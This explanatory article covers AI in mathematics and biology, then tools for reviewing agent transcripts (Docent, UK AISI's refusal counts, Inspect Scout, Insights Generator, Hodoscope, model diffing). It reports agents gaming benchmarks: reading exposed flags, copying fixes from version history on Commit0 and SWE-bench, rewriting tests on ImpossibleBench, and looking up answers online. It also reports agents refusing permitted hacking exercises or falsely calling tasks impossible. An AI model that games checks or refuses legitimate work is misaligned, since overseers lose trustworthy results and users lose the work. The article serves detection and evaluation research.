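Some leading mathematicians think that explanation is the point of mathematics. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 aims to preserve the autonomy of mathematics as AI develops. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that mathematicians worry about how companies publicise AI milestones. This publicity, and uncritical media coverage of it, can give a distorted picture of mathematics, whose primary goal, in Harris's view, is to expand human understanding. Peter Scholze, who in 2018 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, welcomed the declaration. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes him: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding".

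If understanding is the goal, solving a famous problem by machine can resemble reward hacking. Solving such a problem was a good measure of understanding as long as it required somebody to understand something new. The measure works less well if a company can solve the problem by producing 17 million lines that nobody has read.

People have good reason to value the results for themselves, because other work depends on them. Many theorems were proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form, and these no longer need the assumption. For instance, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalized hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the version that Miller's test needs, so the test is now guaranteed to be correct, and anyone can use it without understanding why the hypothesis holds. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*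 (2026) describes the hope that agents will discover improved algorithms, which would be useful in the same way, since an engineer can measure whether an algorithm is faster without knowing how the agent thought of it.

Both sides can be right about different problems. Miller's test only requires the hypothesis to be true, but someone who wants to prove the next theorem needs the ideas in its proof. Many Erdős problems have answers with few uses and solutions with few new ideas. For example, nobody needed the answer to problem 397, and its solution taught specialists nothing new.

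### An enzyme system and a dispute about who found it

Biologists can't check a discovery with Lean. They have to do experiments, and these take far longer than a search through a database.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and an array of repeated DNA sequences. The array resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

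Claude's agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). That is one in 175, a far smaller share than the 30% of Erdős problems for which Aletheia's checker passed an answer. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeated sequences "by eye". Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeated sequence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists perform all of the lab work.

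Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the system was new. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude while using it as a research tool, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He also says he described the system in 2022, according to Martínez Ron (2026) in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*.

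One of the two disagreements here is about whether Mestre's data reached the agents. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre has not accused the company of deliberate copying.

The other is about how far people steered the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mestre thinks people probably guided the agents more than this suggests. "High-level direction" could mean a request to look for unusual enzymes. It could also mean a request to look for reverse transcriptases next to repeated DNA, which would have revealed much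 of the answer.

The agents' transcripts could largely settle the second disagreement, because they contain the instructions and show which agent noticed the repeats, and when. They are less useful for the first because, as with problem 75, they don't show what a model learned in training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The similarity between the two findings isn't strong evidence of copying either. Both groups were studying natural DNA, and two careful searches can find the same thing independently, as two AI systems did with the counterexample to problem 397.

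A literature search would not have alerted Anthropic to Mestre's unpublished work, but asking specialists in reverse transcriptases might have. The Erdős team's count of new results fell when they consulted specialists in the relevant mathematics. Consulting specialists is risky for a company that wants to announce first, because it means showing the finding to possible competitors.

Nobody knows yet how important the enzyme system is. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), as updated in late October, still lists the system's function as unknown. The system may prove as useful as CRISPR or be just another curiosity of viral biology.

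### More ideas than people can test

Other sciences may run into the same shortage of checking time. Google DeepMind interviewed ten of its own researchers and engineers about AI agents in science, and considers how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. It also thinks peer review will need new approaches to cope. These are the expectations of a company that builds such agents, not measurements, but the reasoning is simple. If agents speed up hypothesis generation more than the experiments that test the hypotheses, testing and checking will become the bottleneck.

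A growing backlog of untested hypotheses isn't necessarily bad if the extra ones are good and scientists can tell which to test first. The Erdős study suggests that choosing can be difficult, since people had to examine 200 plausible answers to find four that were new.

Automated searches keep getting larger. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts to answer open questions from research papers, and people still assess the output. At the rates of the Erdős study, that many attempts would give people about 1,150 answers to read, of which about 22 would be new. Newer systems should do better, but more correct proofs also mean more literature searches for people to do, and Feng and colleagues found those harder than checking the proofs.

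## Searching transcripts with language models: Docent and the UK AI Security Institute's review

Language models can do much of the first reading of transcripts. A reviewer asks a question in plain language, a model reads the transcripts, and the reviewer opens the ones it picks out. This is supervised review, but developers also want the tools to reveal behaviour that nobody has described, and they have had some success.

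### The four steps of Docent

Docent is a tool for searching transcripts that Transluce, an AI research organisation, released in March 2025. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, describe what it does in four steps:

1. Summarize. A language model describes the main steps of a run and points out mistakes, surprises and progress. Clicking on part of the summary opens that place in the transcript.
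2. Search. The user types a question, and a model checks every transcript against it. For each match, it writes a short text on how the transcript fits the question.
3. Cluster. A large model proposes categories for these short texts, and a smaller one assigns each text to a category. Docent then adjusts the categories so that they overlap little and leave little out.
4. Intervene. Docent saves the state of the agent's computer during the run. The user can return to a saved point, change something, and let the agent continue from there.

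Docent clusters short answers to one question rather than the agents' raw actions, so it can group two runs on unrelated tasks if the agents failed for the same reason. But anything the question doesn't cover is lost before clustering begins.

The last step lets reviewers test an explanation. If they think a missing tool caused a failure, they can supply the tool and see whether the agent succeeds.

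### What people found with it

Meng and colleagues started with InterCode, a set of fairly easy hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 79 of the tasks five times each and solved 68.6%. The team asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck. Many involved missing software, so they then asked it to cluster the tools the agent had tried to use and couldn't. After they installed the missing packages and switched on network access, the solve rate rose to 78%, or about 37 more of the 395 runs. A short overview from Transluce attributes the increase to the packages alone, but the team switched on network access at the same time, and one task needed it.

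Eleven tasks still had no successful run. The team reviewed these by hand and found that four were broken. One asked who owned an internet address, but the owner had changed since the answer key was written. GPT-4o solved five of the other seven after a small intervention, such as a reminder to look at a file named "hidden".

Interventions also helped to explain two results on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises, a search for "unintended shortcuts" led to a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had simply read the flag in a setup file that was exposed by accident. The team removed the flag from what the agent saw, and it then failed ten times out of ten. (Ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.)

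The other benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents help with harmful requests. One agent refused to plagiarize a short story after an error message revealed a folder called "harmful_tools". When the team shortened the name to "tools", the agent no longer refused. This suggests that the refusal was partly a response to the folder's name, but agents vary from run to run, so a convincing test would repeat both versions several times.

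Claude had once broken off a coding demonstration to look for photos of Yellowstone National Park, and the team wondered whether GPT-4o ever got off track too. They asked Docent whether the agent had done anything "completely irrelevant to the task". The search returned ten examples in which GPT-4o had got stuck and started to write gibberish. In one, it wrote about "chestnut facts" and, later, "Santa Clara transparent registers". Nobody would have thought to search for those phrases. The team's question was broad enough to find them, although the idea for it came from Claude's earlier behaviour.

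Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used Docent on a larger project in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used rubrics to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of behaviour, including shortcuts, instruction violations and failed tool calls. In eight cases, an agent that should have researched an answer on the web instead found the benchmark's answer on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file.

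On a fourth benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. The search also revealed that one standard agent's instructions contained real test questions from the benchmark, so Kapoor and colleagues had to discard that agent's results after paying for the runs.

According to Transluce, more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including leading AI laboratories. Discoveries from transcript searches show that searching can be useful, but not how much it misses. At Docent's release, Meng and colleagues said its summaries often contained false positives, and they had no figures for precision or recall.

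### Why every claim links to a transcript

Many reviewers now ask a coding agent to do the whole analysis, which adds another source of error. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story. Reviewers can't see these mistakes in the finished report, and they have to search hundreds of lines of logs to find the important decisions. In June 2026 Transluce therefore added *analysis plans* to Docent. The coding agent writes down each step, and a person can inspect the plan before it runs.

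A plan has two kinds of steps. A query step selects and sorts records with a database command and gives the same result every time. A reading step sends the selected records to a language model with a written question. In Transluce's demonstration, a query step selected 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a software benchmark, and a reading step had GPT-5.5 score each one for signs of cheating. The exercise took about 15 minutes and revealed real cases of cheating.

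The reader model has to cite the specific passages that support each claim. A reviewer who doubts a claim that an agent cheated can then read the cited passage instead of searching the transcript for evidence or accepting the claim unchecked.

The links back to the transcripts become less direct as a plan gets longer. In an example from Transluce's documentation, 100 separate model calls each read one transcript, and one further call sorts the 100 results into categories. That final call receives only the results, and Transluce notes that a step can cite only what it received directly, so anyone checking a category has to go back through the individual results to the transcripts.

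Links make false claims easy to catch, but they don't help reviewers find what the reader model overlooked, because there is no claim to click on. Users can also skip the inspection by letting plans run without approval, and some of Transluce's sample requests tell the coding agent to do this.

### What 6,390 transcripts did to the scores

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used simpler methods on a bigger collection. Its researchers gave agents built on nine models 71 hacking exercises, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The models came from two companies, which the institute does not name. It labels one company's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. The main score was the share of exercises that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the newest model from each company scored 55%.

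People first read a sample of failed runs from ten of the tasks and wrote down whatever looked odd. The researchers then counted things that need no interpretation, such as the number of messages in each transcript and how often the agent used each tool. Lastly, they searched for specific phrases and had a language model scan a subset of the transcripts for particular statements.

People reading the transcripts had noticed that B4 often refused to work, and the counts showed how often. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent this refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B5 refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of them contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. UK AISI's *Transcript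 analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short public summary of the review, gives the 10% but leaves out B4's refusals.

Other models gave up more politely. A1, B2 and B3 tended to write long resignation messages, one of which began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". On ten tasks that the models failed to solve, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The instructions required a tool call in every message, but these three models made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. Whenever a message lacked one, the software automatically told the model to carry on, which used up some of the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

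The researchers concluded that they could not say what B4 was capable of. Its score was only a lower bound on its ability, because it partly reflected how willing B4 was to attempt the tasks. How far the refusals lowered the score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Refusing a random 30% of attempts would have changed the score little, because nearly every task would still have had several real attempts. But if B4 always refused the same tasks, it never tried to solve them. The researchers plotted one attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of these attempts B4 ran almost no code. This suggests that the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, though ten attempts at the hardest tasks are a small and unrepresentative sample. The team didn't run B4 again with the problem fixed, so its score without the refusals is unknown.

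For the scans, GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decided whether it contained a given statement or its equivalent. The researchers had first tried whole transcripts but got more reliable results from single messages. Scanning 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 runs would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful runs are shorter. Scanning single messages can't detect behaviour that only emerges over several of them, such as an agent promising one thing and then doing another. The scans also skipped the models' hidden reasoning and most of the content of their tool calls, and the researchers checked the results only by looking at some examples.

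### Checking a scanner against people

AISI later worked with the software company Meridian Labs on *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool that makes such scans easier to build and check. A *scanner* is a small program that reads all or part of a transcript and returns a result, such as yes or no, a number or a category. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that some scanners look for fixed text, such as "password", while others ask a language model a question. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use missing tools.

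Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how to build a scanner, using refusals as the example. They began with one that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals that were worded differently. They then wrote a question for a language model to answer, with four options ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal without any attempt at the task. In early tests, the model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise it was reading instead of grading it, so they made the instructions clearer.

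Finally, they compared the scanner's results with labels that one of the researchers had assigned. On 400 transcripts, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is 1 only if both are perfect. The scanner also chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time.

Few scanners will do that well. Refusals are usually explicit, and a single person supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues also changed the definition of one category after seeing the validation results, then tested the new definition on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final version on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric, which would have been a stricter test.

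Their own check of τ-Bench Airline gives a better idea of how reader models handle a difficult judgement. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Two models looked for the flawed tasks with a five-step rubric. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks by hand.

| Judge | Flawed tasks found, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 | 83% | 80% |
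| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed almost no flawed tasks but flagged many sound ones. Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself, since the two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks. Claude agreed with Amazon's team equally often. The recall figures may be slightly too high, because Kirgis and colleagues made their final check after the models had produced a first list.

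Claude's precision of 73% also depends on half of these tasks being flawed. If only 1% had been flawed, fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

Kapoor and colleagues checked their Docent searches only on a sample of flagged logs, which gives some evidence of precision but doesn't show how many cases the searches missed. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling the unflagged transcripts as well. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large such a sample should be, or how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

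### From a sample to the whole collection

Someone has to think of the question a scanner is used to answer. Insights Generator, a system from the AI company Scale AI, uses language models for this step too. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) describe three roles in *Insights Generator*. An *orchestrator* manages the work and writes the report. Each *scout* explores a sample, typically of 50 to 200 transcripts, and proposes patterns that might be worth testing. Each *investigator* tests one proposed pattern on the whole collection or a large part of it.

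To test a pattern, an investigator has a language model extract the relevant facts from each transcript, then uses ordinary code to count them and compare groups, such as successful and failed runs. The investigator then marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report includes only confirmed patterns, each with its prevalence, the transcripts that show it and usually a suggested fix.

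One finding concerned wrong answers to very hard academic questions for which agents had used Python code. In 94 of these 112 answers, the code ran without an error but calculated the wrong thing. Some agents cross-checked their results but never found the mistake, because they checked the calculation and not the method. A person who read only two or three of these transcripts might have blamed each failure on a difficult question and missed the pattern that the count revealed.

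Scale AI tested whether the reports were useful by giving them to professional engineers and asking them to improve an agent within a fixed time. A comparison group received a report written by Claude Code with a team of sub-agents. The engineers didn't know which system had produced their report. The first trial used spreadsheet tasks, and the second used long assignments from law, banking and consulting.

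| Trial | Engineers per group | Score before changes | Score with the rival report | Score with the Insights Generator report | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% | 0.016 |
| Professional assignments | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% | 0.053 |

In the spreadsheet trial, engineers with the Insights Generator report improved the agent by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the other group. If the two reports were equally useful, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. In the harder trial, the gain over the original agent was about one point, or one or two tasks out of 144.

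Everyone in a group received the same report, so the trial compared two particular reports, and another pair from the same two systems might have given a different result. The p-value doesn't account for this. The trial also doesn't test whether dividing work between scouts and investigators helps, because both systems did so. Insights Generator also had a shared database and tools for extracting and counting facts across all the transcripts, which the rival system lacked.

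No group of engineers worked without a report, so some of the 30.4 points may have come from the engineers' own skill. A separate experiment suggests this share could be large. In it, a coding agent raised a spreadsheet agent's pass rate from 41–44% to 78% without reports or transcripts, and to 84% with reports from Insights Generator.

More importantly for reviewers, the trial measured whether a report helps people fix an agent, not how much unknown behaviour the system finds. A harmless but novel strategy might be the most interesting thing in a collection yet offer nothing to fix. Manglik and colleagues did calculate how many known patterns each report covered, but they built the list from the findings of the systems they were comparing, so it omits any pattern that every system missed.

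The scouts' samples also limit what they can find. A sample of 200 transcripts has an 18% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 runs. Eight scouts with separate samples of that size would together have an 80% chance. The collections in the trials held only about 250 transcripts, so a scout could read most of a collection. Larger collections would be a harder test. Scouts can also search the whole collection by keyword or meaning, which helps them find rare behaviour if they know what to search for.

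### A search finds what the question describes

All these methods share the weakness of supervised review. If an agent has copied its answer from somewhere, a scanner for refusals will correctly report no refusal and miss the copying. Refining a scanner can make this worse. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading examples, and narrowing the question to a set of exact conditions. This improves precision, but each condition also excludes some cases, which may include a new variant of the behaviour.

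Dubois and colleagues suggest letting the reader model answer "other" and explain why, as a way to discover cases that the categories don't cover. This should work for behaviour close to what the question asks about. While checking their refusal scanner, they noticed agents that abandoned a task with the excuse that it was unsolvable or that the test computer was faulty. Nobody had planned for that, and an "other" category might have caught it. It would be less likely to catch a copied answer, because copying has nothing to do with refusing.

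Reviewers can also ask a broad question first and narrow it later, as Transluce did when it found the chestnut facts. Broad questions produce more false positives, but that is tolerable in a first search, which only has to identify what to read. They also rely on the reader model to recognize that something is odd. Any reader would notice gibberish, but an exploit may look like routine work, as it did to the model that found nothing suspicious in an agent listing a project's version history. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be a good judge even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for a specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is a good argument for narrow questions but a weaker one for broad questions, which don't specify a behaviour to look for.

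Steps that an agent should have taken and didn't are even harder to find, because there is no text to match. Insights Generator's scouts are instructed to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, search for that, and compare the runs that match with those that don't. For example, if an airline's agents must get a customer's consent before charging a card, a reviewer could search for requests for consent, then list the runs with a charge and no such request. This method works for any step that somebody expects, but it can't reveal a missing precaution that nobody has thought of. It will also wrongly list runs in which the agent asked for consent in unusual words, so a person still has to read the runs on the list.

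## Comparing groups of runs to find an unknown exploit: Hodoscope

Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the exploit only after reading a report of it. The agent used "git log", a command programmers run all the time to list a project's past changes, to find the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Zhong and colleagues had asked the judge to look for anything suspicious or problematic, so a broader question would hardly have helped. They suspect that the model had seen little about this exploit in training.

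They therefore built Hodoscope, which compares groups of runs and shows a person what one group does more than the others, without having to recognize any single action as bad. They observed that misbehaviour is seldom spread evenly. A strong model may exploit a loophole that a weaker one never finds, and a loophole in one benchmark affects only the runs on that benchmark.

### From transcripts to a map

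Hodoscope first splits each transcript into actions, each made up of one tool call and the environment's response. A language model then describes each action in two lines of about ten words, the first for what the agent did and the second for its probable reason. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in the Django web framework, the summary should be something like "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic".

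The instructions forbid the names of projects, files and functions in the summary, because those names would make actions cluster by project. The summary must also indicate if the action failed. The team refined these instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating, until similar actions in different projects got similar embeddings.

Each embedding has 3,072 numbers. t-SNE, a standard method designed to keep close neighbours together, reduces these to two, so every action becomes a point on a flat map. A reviewer opens the map in a web browser and clicks on a point to read the summary and the original action. Producing the summaries accounts for most of the cost. One collection of 11,855 actions cost about $35 to process, or 0.3 cents per action.

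### Subtracting the other groups

For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills, so a group doesn't get a higher density just because it has more actions. If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and there are K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ f_h(p)

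where the sum runs over all the other groups h. The map shows places with a positive difference in red and places with a negative one in blue.

The physicists' classification without labels ranks events by the ratio of two densities, which can be very large where one group has a single stray event and the other has none. Hodoscope uses the difference between the densities, which stays small in such cases, so it favours behaviour that a group shows often.

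The reviewer can explore the red areas by eye or follow a reading order that the tool suggests. The order starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, the tool repeatedly picks the action i with the highest

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min ‖x_i − x_j‖

Here x_i is the action's position on the map, and the second factor is the distance to the nearest action j that the tool has already picked. Without this factor, the reviewer would read one near-copy after another. The weight w turns positive differences into numbers from 0.1 to 1 and negative ones into numbers from 0 to 0.1.

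This example uses made-up numbers for three groups, A, B and C. Differences on the map range from −0.10 to 0.27.

| Action by group A | Density in A | Density in B | Density in C | Difference | Weight | Distance from first pick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the version history | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.00 | – | picked first |
| Lists the version history again | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
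| Changes a settings file | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Reads a source file | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.18 |

At the first action, groups B and C have an average density of 0.03, so the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The second pick is the change to the settings file. Another look at the version history would add little. Reading source files is group A's most common action in the table, but the other groups do it slightly more.

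### The copied code in Commit0

OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, publishes a ranking of models along with their full transcripts. One of its tests is Commit0, the benchmark where agents could copy the missing code from the version history. Zhong and colleagues discovered the copying by comparing the transcripts of 15 models on Commit0. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of version-history commands stood out. Such commands made up 163 of the model's 940 actions.

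*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes a simple repair. Agents now get a "shallow" copy of the project, which leaves out the earlier versions. OpenHands reran the models after this change.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
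| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost two. An agent could easily lose two tasks out of 16 by chance on a second attempt. DeepSeek's model also got faster after the repair, although an agent that can no longer copy should need more time. The table lists only the models the team counts as affected, so it doesn't show how much other scores moved between the two rounds. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong, because its transcripts, score and runtime are all consistent with copying. For the other models, the drop in score is weak evidence unless their transcripts are checked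 too.

Neubig adds that MiniMax-M2.5 did well on other benchmarks, and blames the test setup instead of the model.

### Two known exploits

The team also checked whether Hodoscope would reveal known exploits. One involved IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that its developers had tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. They had used outdated copies of the projects that still contained the later history, including the fixes for those bugs. A technical review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, reports that the developers corrected the score from 81.4% to 76.2% after a new evaluation.

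Zhong and colleagues compared this model's actions with those of four others. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions, or 2%, used "git log", but they formed a cluster that a reviewer could identify within minutes. In later tests, the team used a wider rule that also counted "git show", which displays a single past change. This rule matched 132 actions.

The other exploits came from ImpossibleBench, a set of impossible coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The comparison was between two groups of GPT-5 runs, with about 7,000 actions on ordinary tasks and 26,000 on impossible ones. The impossible tasks had several clusters of their own, which separated different kinds of cheating. In one, the agent rewrote the tests. In others, it added special cases to the code, or made the program keep track of earlier calls so that it could give the answers the tests expected. Reviewers had to look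 at 12 actions to identify every kind, more than in either of the other investigations, but each of the three took less than ten minutes.

The team describes the rediscoveries as blind, but Zhong and Raghunathan helped create ImpossibleBench and knew how agents cheat on it, which makes a red cluster easier to interpret. The Commit0 discovery is better evidence because nobody on the team knew of the loophole. Still, the tool's makers were the only reviewers in all three cases, and someone who did not build the map might take longer to read it.

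### How much reading the comparison saves

To measure a reviewer's effort without relying on anyone's judgement, the team wrote strict rules to identify clear cases of cheating, such as changing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in the suggested order, up to and including the first match. They repeated this ten times on random halves of the data and switched off parts of the tool to see what each contributed.

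| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | IQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that match the rule* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

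Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random reading. On Commit0, the sixfold saving meant reading one action instead of six. Random reading was quick there because matching actions were common, and it takes about 1/p actions on average to find a match when a share p of them match. The count also starts inside the group already known to have cheated. A reviewer of Commit0 would have had to choose among 15 groups, although reading the first suggested action from each would still take only minutes.

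Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two collections, starting with the densest parts of the group's own map worked almost as well. Summaries mattered most for IQuest, where the reviewer would have read ten times as many actions without them. Spreading the picks across the map without weighting them by density was worse than random reading, probably because it sends the reviewer to isolated points at the edges.

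A reviewer also has to recognize the case when it comes up, and the count doesn't measure whether they do. Among the first 20 suggested actions, an average of only 1.2 matched the rule on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on IQuest. A reviewer who sees a single "git log" among 20 actions may well dismiss it, as Claude did. The map helps because it shows dozens of similar commands by the same model around that point and few by other models.

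### Ordinary within its own group

About one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions was part of the copying, so an outlier detector applied only to that model's runs would have no basis for flagging it. The copying was unusual only in comparison with what other models did.

The team therefore adapted HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to compare groups too. They used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how badly they fitted those clusters. They also used the correct answers, which a real reviewer wouldn't have, to choose the best cluster size for each collection. HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope on all three collections, and on IQuest it took three times as many actions as random reading.

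An action can fail to fit the other groups because it is a one-off, such as a garbled command, or because the target group keeps doing something that the others don't. The HDBSCAN ranking treats both alike, so the reviewer may have to get through many one-offs before reaching a repeated behaviour. Density differences separate the two, since a one-off might have a density of 0.01 in its own group and 0 elsewhere, a difference of 0.01, while the version-history cluster in the example above has a difference of 0.27.

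### What a comparison can hide

Because the method favours dense regions, a single odd run will form no cluster and will probably go unnoticed. The comparison also doesn't reveal an exploit that all the groups use equally often, because its density difference is zero.

The choice of groups therefore matters a lot. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at the coding company Cursor that measured how far scores fell when agents could no longer look up the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6 would probably have exposed the lookups, whereas comparing it with Composer might have hidden them because Composer relied on them too.

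The summaries can also hide exploits, because they leave out file names. If an agent opens a file of correct answers, the summary may show only that it read a file, and the action may sit in the middle of the most ordinary cluster on the map. Hodoscope treats every action separately, so it is poorly suited to behaviour that can only be recognized across several actions.

Most differences between models are harmless. *AgentHabit* (2026) labels how agents behave on everyday tasks, and a simple classifier using those labels matched runs to the right model 92.2% of the time across 28 pairs of models, where guessing would give 50%. Models evidently have consistent habits, which helps a method that compares them. But it also means that a reviewer will find many red clusters that reflect only harmless habits, such as a preferred way of debugging.

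Developers with access to the models themselves have another way to look for rare behaviour. Goodfire proposes to exaggerate whatever a round of training has changed. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the method replaces the new model's scores with

amplified = after + α (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the scores from the two versions and α is a positive number. Suppose that training raised the odds of a harmful next word, compared with a single harmless alternative, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, the amplified odds are 1 in 100, because the method applies the tenfold increase a second time. A reviewer then needs far fewer samples to see the behaviour. But this produces new text from an altered model, so it can suggest what to look for in existing transcripts without showing whether it ever happened there.

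### Letting a model describe the difference

Hodoscope shows where groups of runs differ, and a person then describes how. Other tools generate the description automatically. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that such tools are useful because people write the standard tests for new models, so those tests cover only the risks that people have already thought of.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools. Both started from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. In the first tool, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the tool clusters these differences and turns each cluster into a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". This method resembles the earlier *VibeCheck* (2024). The second tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the internal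 activity of a model reading the answers into many separate features, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such features to compare whole datasets.

The team tested each description on 500 new prompts. Its *frequency* is the share of prompts where it applies to either answer, and its *accuracy* is the share of those where it correctly identifies the model. One model had been trained on risky financial advice, and the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency (17 prompts). A single score combining the two measures could have ranked this serious difference below a trivial one that applied to every prompt.

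The two tools did about equally well. Both detected that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The sparse autoencoder tended to describe details, such as more vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model described the tables.

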